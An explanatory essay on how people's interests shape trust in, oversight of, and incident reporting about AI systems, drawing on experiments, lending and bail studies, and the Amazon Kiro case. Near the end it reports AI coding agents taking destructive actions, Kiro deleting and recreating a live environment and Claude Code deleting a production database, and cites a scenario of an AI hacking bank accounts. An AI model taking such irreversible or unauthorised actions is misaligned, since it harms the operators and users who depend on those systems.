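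Grok's reputation may not be a good guide to its answers. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* reports on a study that found Grok's judgments on contested issues similar to those of its competitors. On X, both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. When both checked the same post, though, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. Users therefore have some reason to care which of the two produced a fact-check, but the party people associate with each is a poor basis for choosing between them.

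### Accusations of political bias

Politicians and business leaders have begun to accuse AI systems of favoring one side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such accusations in an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget works like a household's. They discussed this belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

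Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a blank screen
- a note that AI systems can be biased, without naming a direction, and that developers try to correct this
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed
- the same warning with information about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

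Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest warning. The strongest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and the milder warning reduced it by 23%. Of the people who saw the blank screen, 34.4% gave up the mistaken view entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the note about bias in general, so people were responding to the idea that ChatGPT was against their side, not just to a reminder that AI systems have flaws.

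In their conversations with ChatGPT, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but they didn't dismiss its points more often. DiGiuseppe and Robison regard this extra writing and arguing as what theories of motivated reasoning predict. It resembles the effort that people in other experiments put into testing unwelcome claims.

A reasonable person would also discount a source after reading that it was slanted, and might question it more closely. If party loyalty caused the effect, it should have been larger among strong partisans and people who especially distrusted the other party, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant differences of this kind. The effect also didn't depend on whether the participant's own party tends to hold the mistaken view. On this evidence, ordinary caution explains the result at least as well as motivated trust does.

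Democrats were warned that ChatGPT leaned toward Republican sources, and Republicans that it leaned toward Democratic ones, but both groups then talked to the same system. The warnings reduced its persuasive effect about equally in both parties. Anyone who wants the public to disregard an AI's unwelcome answers can therefore reduce their influence by alleging bias, whether or not the allegation is true. However, ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect after the strongest warning.

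Elon Musk's complaint that Grok gave too much credibility to established news media is a real example of such an allegation. He was making this kind of objection before Grok existed, so he did not invent it for his dispute with Altman. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an April 2023 news report in which he blamed left-wing bias in AI on "woke" training data. The objection has some support, since they also cite several studies that found a left-wing slant in what language models write about American politics.

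Musk did not apply his general complaint about training data evenly, though. He posted ChatGPT's answer in his favor, although the complaint would also cover ChatGPT. One could argue that an AI deserves extra credit when it sides against the head of its own company, but that would not favor ChatGPT over Grok, since both had done so.

### Agreeing with one's own judgment

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied psychologists who received an AI's advice on triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care and what kind they need. The psychologists trusted the AI more, and were more willing to accept its advice, when it agreed with their own assessment.

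Up to a point, people should trust an AI more when it agrees with their politics or prior judgment, for the same reason that a homeowner with a strong insurance claim should trust an AI more after it calls the claim valid. But a psychologist would be wrong to treat an AI's agreement as proof that it reasoned well, because it can reach the right conclusion about one patient for bad reasons and then be wrong about the next.

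*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people notice bad reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had altered much of the reasoning by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

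Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = .82), so agreement accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in trust. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error (r = −.29). About two-thirds of participants noticed contradictions and invented details, but only 39% noticed a missing step, and people agreed with reasoning that had a missing step almost as much as with reasoning that had no errors. When the AI used confident phrases such as "without doubt", people found fewer errors but did not agree with it or trust it more.

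Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict are less likely to examine the reasoning behind it. That may be true, but the causation could also run the other way, since spotting a contradiction is a good reason to agree less. The averages suggest this happened, with agreement at 4.21 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound and 3.52 when it contained a contradiction. To test whether agreement makes people careless, researchers would need to ask for each person's own verdict first, then show them an AI randomly assigned to agree or disagree.

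A later experiment by some of the same researchers found that people don't always want an AI to agree with them. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people first filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisors would answer as follows:

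- The first recommends the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- The second also recommends the party, but because going would be good for your reputation.
- The third recommends staying home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not wearing yourself out.

Participants most often chose to consult the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both and 29% for the one that matched only the decision). The researchers suggest that people may seek advice to hear an alternative, as long as it rests on values they accept.

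This is modest evidence against the idea that people simply prefer whichever AI agrees with them. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have leaned toward staying home all along. People can also want to hear from an advisor without believing it. When participants considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as drafting a message to a friend, they no longer favored the one that disagreed with them. When the advisor would act without their review, 38% of choices were for no advisor.

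### How large is the effect?

The political experiments used different scales, but rough conversions into standard deviations make them comparable. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. It means a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figures for Liu and Moore apply to someone whose views are one standard deviation from the average.

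| Experiment | What the figure compares | Approximate difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and Moore | Willingness to act on a verdict that fits one's views and on one that doesn't | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Liu and Moore | Trust in the AI for the same two verdicts | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, citizens | Dismissing a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan or a Dutch name | 0.22, possibly zero |
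| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, civil servants | The same | Reversed |
| He and colleagues, true headlines | Change in trust after a check by a like-minded or an opposing chatbot | 0.20 |
| He and colleagues, false headlines | The same | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Persuasion without a warning and with the strongest one | 0.24 |

The effect is clearest when people decide what to do about an AI's verdict, or when they have just read that the AI is against their side. It is weaker and less consistent when they say how much they trust the AI. It did not appear when chatbots correctly exposed false headlines, among officials who had just lived through a scandal about discrimination, or in the small study in Rome, where people did not discount the AI's estimates more when these went against their politics. None of these experiments fully separates a wish to believe something from an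 existing reason to believe it, so even the effects of about 0.2 may be only partly due to motivated reasoning.

Politics made a much larger difference to which AI people chose to ask. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 293 people could pick either chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each used. The left-leaning one attracted 89% of liberals but only 36% of conservatives. Outside the experiment, users of Grok and Perplexity on X had sorted themselves in a similar way.

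Choosing a like-minded source can be reasonable, as the example of the two biased sources showed, but in this case it could lead people to a less accurate chatbot. The left-leaning chatbot correctly identified 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%, partly because of the outlets each could search. When a chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline in the second experiment, users' trust in that headline fell by about one point out of five. Even people who respond to every chatbot in the same way can be misinformed if their politics lead them to the less accurate one.

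## What happens to human oversight when only unwelcome outputs are checked?

When reviewers check only the outputs they dislike, they miss the errors that suit them, which makes their record of the AI's mistakes misleading. This can happen even if they do every check carefully and honestly.

Suppose a lender's AI system screens 1,000 loan applications. It approves 600, including 60 that don't meet the lender's standards, and denies 400, including 40 that do. A human reviewer can check any decision against the applicant's full file and reverse it. The reviewer earns a bonus for each loan, so they check all 400 denials and none of the approvals. They find the 40 wrong denials, reverse them and enter them in an error log.

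The AI was slightly too lenient, approving 600 of the 1,000 applicants when 580 qualified. But it looks too strict in the log, because the 40 errors now recorded there are all wrong denials. Its approvals and denials were equally accurate (10% of each were wrong), so accuracy alone gave no reason to check only the denials. After the review, 640 applicants get loans, and the 60 remaining errors are all wrong approvals, which benefit the reviewer.

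The lender reads the log and makes the AI less strict. Wrong denials fall to 20, but wrong approvals rise to 110:

| | Original AI | Loosened AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals | 600 | 670 |
| Wrong approvals | 60 | 110 |
| Denials | 400 | 330 |
| Wrong denials | 40 | 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 130 |
| Errors in the log | 40 | 20 |
| Errors left after review | 60 | 110 |

Logged errors halve, but total errors rise from 100 to 130. The errors left after review nearly double, because the reviewer catches every wrong denial but no wrong approvals. A lender who sees only the log will probably think the change worked, and may loosen the system again. If the lender kept loosening it until the AI approved everyone, the reviewer would have no denials to check and the log would be empty, even though 420 of the 1,000 approvals would be wrong.

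The reviewer may sincerely believe the approvals are sound, which would be motivated trust. But the log would look the same if the lender, out of kindness, had told an unbiased reviewer to recheck every rejection. Checking only the rejections damages the record, whatever the motive.

The lender will discover some wrong approvals later, when borrowers stop paying. But this can take months, many unqualified borrowers repay anyway, and the people who handle the defaults may have no contact with the reviewer.

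### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. To measure a new test's accuracy, they compare its results with those of a more definitive procedure, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are unpleasant and carry some risk, so doctors mostly order them for patients whose test was positive. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the sick people the test missed, and the test seems better at detecting disease than it is. They also leave out most of the healthy people the test correctly cleared, so it seems worse at identifying healthy people than it is.

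In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct for selective checking. It uses the checked cases to estimate how often each kind of result is wrong, then applies those rates to all the results, checked and unchecked.

In the loan example, suppose that someone also checks 60 of the original AI's 600 approvals, chosen at random, and finds 6 errors. That is an error rate of 10%, which implies about 60 wrong approvals in all. The lender can then estimate how often the AI approves people who qualify. Bayes' rule gives:

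P(approved | qualified) = P(qualified | approved) × P(approved) / P(qualified)

= (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 = 93%

Without the correction, the lender would count only the 460 checked cases and get a very different picture:

| | Checked cases only | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants whom the AI approved | 54 of 94 (57%) | 540 of 580 (93%) |
| Unqualified applicants whom the AI denied | 360 of 366 (98%) | 360 of 420 (86%) |

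In the uncorrected figures, the AI denies loans to almost half of qualified applicants and rarely approves unqualified ones. The checked cases are all accurate, but 87% of them are denials, compared with 40% of all the AI's decisions.

The correction works only if the reviewer has checked some approvals, because otherwise the lender has no error rate to apply to the 600. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds 6 errors in 60 approvals, the 600 could plausibly contain anywhere from about 30 to 120 wrong approvals. That is enough to show that the log is badly incomplete, but a sample of this size could easily fail to show that loosening the AI had raised wrong approvals from 60 to 110.

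Begg and Greenes's method also assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, an output's chance of being checked does not depend on whether it is wrong. Random selection guarantees this. A reviewer who picks which approvals to check may violate this assumption, for example by choosing the 60 with the tidiest paperwork. If only one of those is wrong, the estimate for all 600 will be 10 wrong approvals instead of 60.

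The lender can allow for uneven checking if it depends only on something in the records. Suppose 100 of the approvals are for large loans, with 30 errors, and 500 are for small loans, also with 30 errors. The reviewer checks 40 large loans and finds 12 errors, then checks 50 small ones and finds 3. Pooling these gives 15 errors in 90 checks, which wrongly implies 100 errors in all. Treating the two sizes separately gives the right answer:

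(12/40 × 100) + (3/50 × 500) = 30 + 30 = 60

Correcting for selective checking requires assuming that the records capture why a reviewer checked some outputs and not others. That assumption fails if the reviewer goes by an unrecorded hunch. A reviewer with a bonus at stake may avoid checking approvals that feel doubtful, so the assumption is least plausible where motivated trust is strongest.

The checks must also be accurate. A reviewer who wants more approvals may see mistakes in denials that were correct. If they wrongly reversed 30 of the 360 correct denials, the log would contain 70 "errors", 30 of which would be the reviewer's own mistakes. Checking a random selection wouldn't prevent this, because the reviewer would judge those cases with the same bias.

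### Why experiments can miss errors people agree with

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they don't depend on anyone's log. But the usual way of scoring reliance leaves out the same errors. Participants typically give their own judgment, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe four outcomes that other researchers had proposed for such experiments:

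| First judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgment | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgment | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Over-reliance |

Researchers combine these into two scores, each of which is 1 at best:

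relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

In all four outcomes, the person and the AI disagree at first. Von Felten and colleagues explain that cases of agreement don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same conclusion independently. This rule is sensible for measuring how far advice changes people's minds, but it leaves out most of the favorable errors that people let through, because someone who wants a particular answer will often have reached it before seeing the AI's advice.

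The loan reviewer is an extreme example. Suppose their first judgment is to approve all 1,000 applicants, and they open a file only when the AI disagrees. They then:

- keep their own judgment on the 40 wrong denials, which counts as correct self-reliance
- switch to the AI's on the 360 correct denials, which counts as correct AI reliance
- agree with the AI from the start on all 600 approvals, which doesn't count at all.

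The reviewer scores 40/40 on self-reliance and 360/360 on AI reliance. Both scores are perfect, even though the reviewer let through 60 wrong approvals without checking any of them. A researcher who also counted correct final decisions would find 940 out of 1,000 and know that something had gone wrong, but could not tell what it was from the reliance scores.

Raees and Papangelis point out that the rate at which people agree with an AI doesn't show how its advice influenced them, so counting every agreement as reliance wouldn't solve this. It would be better to measure how often people look at the evidence before they accept an AI's answer, with separate figures for answers they want and answers they don't. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, who seldom have the kind of stake in the outcome that a loan officer has, so evidence from real workplaces is especially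 useful.

### Loan officers who asked again

A large European bank gave its loan officers a scoring system that they could not overrule. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined what the officers did when the system produced a score they didn't want. A statistical formula rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using information such as the customer's income, debts and payment history. The system automatically rejected applications rated worse than a cutoff. The officer could then give up, or change the customer's details and run the system again.

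Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms. The bonus didn't depend on whether customers repaid, because a separate unit took over each loan after the officer made it.

The data cover 242,011 applications, which 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. On average, the officers ran the system 1.83 times per application, and in one case 69 times. In January 2009, the bank responded to the financial crisis by tightening the cutoff from 14 to 11, without changing the formula. A rating of 12 had been a pass and was now a fail, although it meant the same thing about the customer. Average runs changed as follows:

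| First rating | Before January 2009 | After January 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (a pass throughout) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 12 (a pass, then a fail) | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 15 (a fail throughout) | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Officers therefore began to question ratings of 12 only once those ratings cost them money. They put less effort into ratings of 15, which were now further from the cutoff and harder to turn into a pass. The change in the cutoff makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of passes and fails, because applications that fail could differ from those that pass in many other ways.

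When reruns changed the final result, the change usually favored the officers. Of the applications that failed at first, 15.8% (roughly 5,600 by the paper's counts) ended up passing, while only 0.4% of those that passed at first (roughly 800) ended up failing.

Berg and colleagues used data on which customers defaulted within a year to test whether officers were only correcting typing errors, which a rejection gives them good reason to look for. If they were, customers with the same final rating should have defaulted equally often, however many runs it had taken. But among loans that only just passed before 2009, the default rate was 7.1% after one or two runs and 12.2% after three or more. After the bank moved the cutoff, the rates for loans that only just passed were 7.8% and 10.1%. For customers whose ratings were two notches better, extra runs made little or no difference to the default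 rate.

Customers also defaulted more often when the officer had spent less time on each run, and when the changes had reduced the customer's recorded debts or expenses. An officer needs documents to add income, but can reduce the recorded debts by leaving some out.

On the afternoon of May 4, 2009, for example, an officer entered a customer's request for a €4,000 loan. The customer had debts of €23,000, and the rating was 12, a fail. The officer raised the customer's monthly income by €50, which made no difference, and then lowered the debts to €10,000, which produced a pass. The officer next tried €19,000, got another fail, changed the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan. The five runs took 13 minutes.

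That officer can hardly have believed that the final figure was a correction. This is closer to deliberate manipulation than to motivated trust, and the bank's records can't show how many other officers had convinced themselves that their changes were right. But incentives can affect lenders' risk ratings even in a controlled setting. Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid loan officers in India under different schemes to assess real applications, covering 14,675 lending decisions. Officers with strong incentives to approve loans gave applicants systematically better risk ratings, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations.

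The European bank's official systems kept only the last run for each application and deleted the rest. Anyone who relied on those records would have concluded that officers always obeyed the scoring system. They would also have found that 13% of applications failed, whereas 20% of all runs had failed. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier runs only because one risk management system had archived them. The officers generally didn't know about this archive, and the bank had rarely used it.

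The bank had taken away the officers' power to overrule the system, but they still controlled what went into it, so their interests could still affect its decisions. In the version later published in a finance journal, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues report that manipulation was widespread, that low-performing officers did more of it toward the end of the year, and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

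### Judges who depart from risk scores

A defendant who commits a crime after release can damage an American judge's career. Judges in Virginia, who need the state legislature to reappoint them every eight years, said this in interviews for Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). Releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

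Part of the reason is that courts, too, find out about only some of their errors. A released defendant can commit a crime, which shows that the release was a mistake, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have done so. The reviewer in the loan example chose to check only one side, whereas a decision to jail someone prevents that check even when the judge is entirely impartial.

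Virginia introduced a risk score statewide in 2002 to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. People convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of that cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges' decisions, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

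Fear of blame could explain this, but it can't explain the study's finding that judges were systematically lenient with young people, who had higher risk scores because they reoffend more often. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would have used those scores to justify incarcerating them. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4.

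Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency with a long tradition of holding young people less responsible for their crimes. The risk score predicts reoffending but doesn't measure responsibility, so a judge who thinks it perfectly accurate can still have a good reason to depart from it. In the revised journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) described the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives."

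Other departures had practical causes. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about the same tool, found that its use depended partly on whether the community had alternative programs to send people to. Judges also had reason to expect little from the predictions, since the model Stevenson and Doleac built themselves under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. And most sentences followed guilty pleas, many of which involved a deal with a prosecutor, so some departures weren't the judge's idea.

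The study's best hint that judges acted out of self-interest comes from its results for sex offenders, for whom Virginia used a separate tool. High scores allowed longer sentences than the guidelines otherwise did, while low scores left the guidelines unchanged. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for this group fell overall after Virginia introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime. They didn't test this directly, but if they are right, judges valued favorable scores partly as protection from blame, as Judge Hall did in Esthappan's interviews.

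### Following advice that shifts the blame

A change in Kentucky's bail rules lets researchers separate the cover an algorithm's recommendation gives judges from the information the algorithm provides. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when they set bail. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the formula for the risk levels stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analyzed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group.

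Release without money bail became about 50% more common among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cutoff.

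In theory, a judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. On Albright's interpretation, the recommendation changed who would take the blame, because a judge who followed it could point to the legislature if something went wrong. If so, the judges relied more on the algorithm without trusting its predictions more.

Judges could still reject the recommendation by phone with a reason as short as "flight risk." According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median Kentucky judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time.

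The recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of this gap arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone. When Albright allowed each judge to have responded differently to the new law, the gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. It is unclear why these judges followed the recommendation less, and Black defendants still benefited less overall, but statewide averages alone would have suggested much more selective adherence by individual judges than Albright found.

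In another bail system, by contrast, judges were more likely to override an algorithm when it recommended detention. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they overrode 54% of recommendations to detain a defendant and 12% of recommendations to release one. Fear of blame evidently doesn't make judges everywhere prefer harsh advice.

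The difference between 12% and 54% isn't an acceptance gap, because recommendations to detain may be mistaken far more often than recommendations to release. A defendant can be classed as high-risk and still be more likely than not to behave if released.

The judges also knew things that the algorithm didn't use, including details of the current charges and signs of mental illness, which could justify many overrides. Yet 90% of the judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm than it would have made. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the researchers found signs that they made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. A court that banned all overrides to prevent biased ones would also lose this minority's good judgment.

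### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would act as a safeguard against a discriminatory AI. In its experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions using AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

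The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased decisions, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterward, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override an AI.

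The equal rates don't show an acceptance gap, and they could mean that people failed to notice the discrimination. A biased recommendation is hard to recognize in a single case because there is usually a respectable reason to prefer one applicant. The pattern shows only when someone compares many decisions, including those that nobody objected to. An overseer who looks closely only at recommendations they disagree with will rarely make that comparison. If the AI shares their prejudices, they will most easily accept the decisions they most need to examine.

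## How do interests shape what is reported as an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Regulators, journalists and researchers learn how AI systems fail largely from reports of these incidents. The organization that ran the system usually knows the most about what happened, but it often has the most to lose from a report.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that suggests drug doses. It suggests too high a dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient spends the evening dizzy and confused. Somebody at the hospital must make three judgments before filing a report:

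- Harm occurred. But the patient was already ill, and the illness could explain the dizziness.
- The AI caused it. But the nurse should have checked the dose.
- It was serious enough to report. But the patient went home the next day.

Each objection is plausible, and any one of them is enough to keep the event out of the record. Self-serving attribution, the tendency to explain successes and failures in the way that reflects best on oneself or one's organization, can make all three more convincing. If the AI had caught an overdose instead, the same staff might have credited the hospital for choosing good software.

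A slight bias at each step adds up. Suppose there are 100 real incidents, and a neutral reviewer correctly says yes to each of the three questions 90% of the time. If the answers are independent, this reviewer reports 0.9^3 = 73% of the incidents. A reviewer who says yes 70% of the time reports only 0.7^3 = 34%. Few of the second reviewer's decisions would look outrageous in a case file, but that reviewer reports fewer than half as many incidents as the neutral one.

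### Blaming and crediting computers

People make self-serving attributions even in simple tasks. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, an experiment on hand-eye coordination, participants could generally tell what had caused an error, but they still tended to blame the environment for their mistakes and credit themselves for their successes.

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, studied how people divide blame and credit between themselves and a computer. They had 80 people work with a computer whose "personality" was either similar to their own or different. People with a similar computer blamed it less and themselves more after a failure, and gave it more of the credit after a success, than people with a dissimilar one did. People who had more control over the outcome held themselves more responsible for it, whether it was good or bad.

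Later experiments did not find that people reliably blame machines for failures and take credit for successes. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, asked 30 students about the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. The students tended to blame themselves when they couldn't find something in the help menu and to blame the assistant when it offered a useless tip, but the differences could have been due to chance. A follow-up with 202 Office users, *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), again found no consistent self-serving pattern, although users blamed assistants more for failures when the assistants were more autonomous.

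*Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar, 2022) reports an experiment in which 31 students went on a treasure hunt with a phone app as their teammate and were then told, at random, that they had come 1st or 68th out of 74. The rank they were given made no significant difference to how much control they claimed over the game (p = .06) or how much intention they attributed to the app (p = .15). With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

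A larger recent test used ChatGPT. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 24 reasoning questions to 342 Chinese undergraduates, 228 of whom could consult the chatbot, which was right about two-thirds of the time. After learning whether an answer was correct, students rated from 1 to 7 how far their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the question had contributed. Ren averaged the first two ratings as "internal" causes and the last two as "external" ones, and calculated:

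bias = ½ × [(internal − external) after correct answers + (external − internal) after wrong answers]

Students who used ChatGPT freely scored 0.42 on average. Those who also had to answer three questions about their own reasoning before they settled on an answer scored 0.21.

A positive score isn't necessarily a bias, though. When ChatGPT was wrong, students who used it freely ended up with its answer 62% of the time, so it may well have contributed to many of their mistakes. Students who had to reflect ended up with its wrong answers 40% of the time, so they had less reason to blame it. A better measure would compare how much each student blamed the AI with how much its advice had changed their answer.

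In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people can even shift responsibility away from a machine. In four studies, 1,801 people imagined a bank employee who handled loans with either an AI or a human colleague. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against qualified applicants, and nobody could tell which of the two had caused it. Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the colleague was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI has little autonomy.

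Their fourth study also contains signs of self-serving attribution. Participants assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned another employee, both with an AI colleague (56 points versus 64) and with a human colleague (45 versus 55). The mistakes were imaginary, so nobody had a job or a reputation to protect, and the researchers did not preregister the studies.

People can benefit from blaming a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine or another person, and other participants then decided how much to reward them. People whose machine caused a bad outcome were rewarded more than people who caused one themselves. Delegating to a person did not have this effect. A preliminary study, *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), found that people also blame themselves less after following a bad suggestion from a computer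 than after following one from a person.

People attribute harm to an AI more when the AI chose the harmful step than when its user did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had told it to hack, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, they rated the user's at 51 and the AI's at 80.

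### Amazon and the coding agent Kiro

Four people told the Financial Times that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's account, they said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

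In a public rebuttal in February 2026, Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the event's harm, cause and seriousness. It described the event as a "brief service interruption" and said no customer had contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also objects to calling such an event an outage. Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event "extremely limited" because it affected one tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions.

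Misconfigured access can be a real cause of an incident. An agent that lacks permission to delete a live system can't delete it, and an engineer with the same excessive permission could have done the same damage. Correcting the permissions guards against accidents by both agents and engineers. Amazon says it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

But an accident can have more than one cause. If the newspaper's sources are right, the deletion required both the excessive permission and Kiro's choice to delete. Amazon called the AI's involvement a "coincidence" because the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but in this case no person did.

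Whether the AI agent's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often engineers and agents each make this mistake. Suppose that engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete a live system once in 100,000 changes, and that an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. If both make the same number of changes, about 99% of these accidents will involve the agent, even though a person could have caused any of them. Neither Amazon's statement nor the press accounts include these rates, so the dispute over "coincidence" remains open.

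Unusually, Amazon both employed the engineers and made the tool. GeekWire points out that stories about AI-caused outages are especially unwelcome to Amazon because it sells AI agents to its cloud customers. Blaming an engineer's settings was therefore probably less damaging to the company than blaming Kiro would have been. This is a reason to examine Amazon's explanation closely, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

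Alexey Grigorev, an engineer with no product to defend, described a similar accident differently. He was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, when it deleted his website's live database. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He blamed himself, as participants in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues did, but he also explained what the agent had contributed.

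The Financial Times had also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon replied that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. If the spokesperson was right, the denial was accurate about AWS, but many readers would have taken it to mean there had been no second event.

A separate dispute followed in March 2026, after four severe incidents in a week on Amazon's retail website. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw both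 versions of the note.

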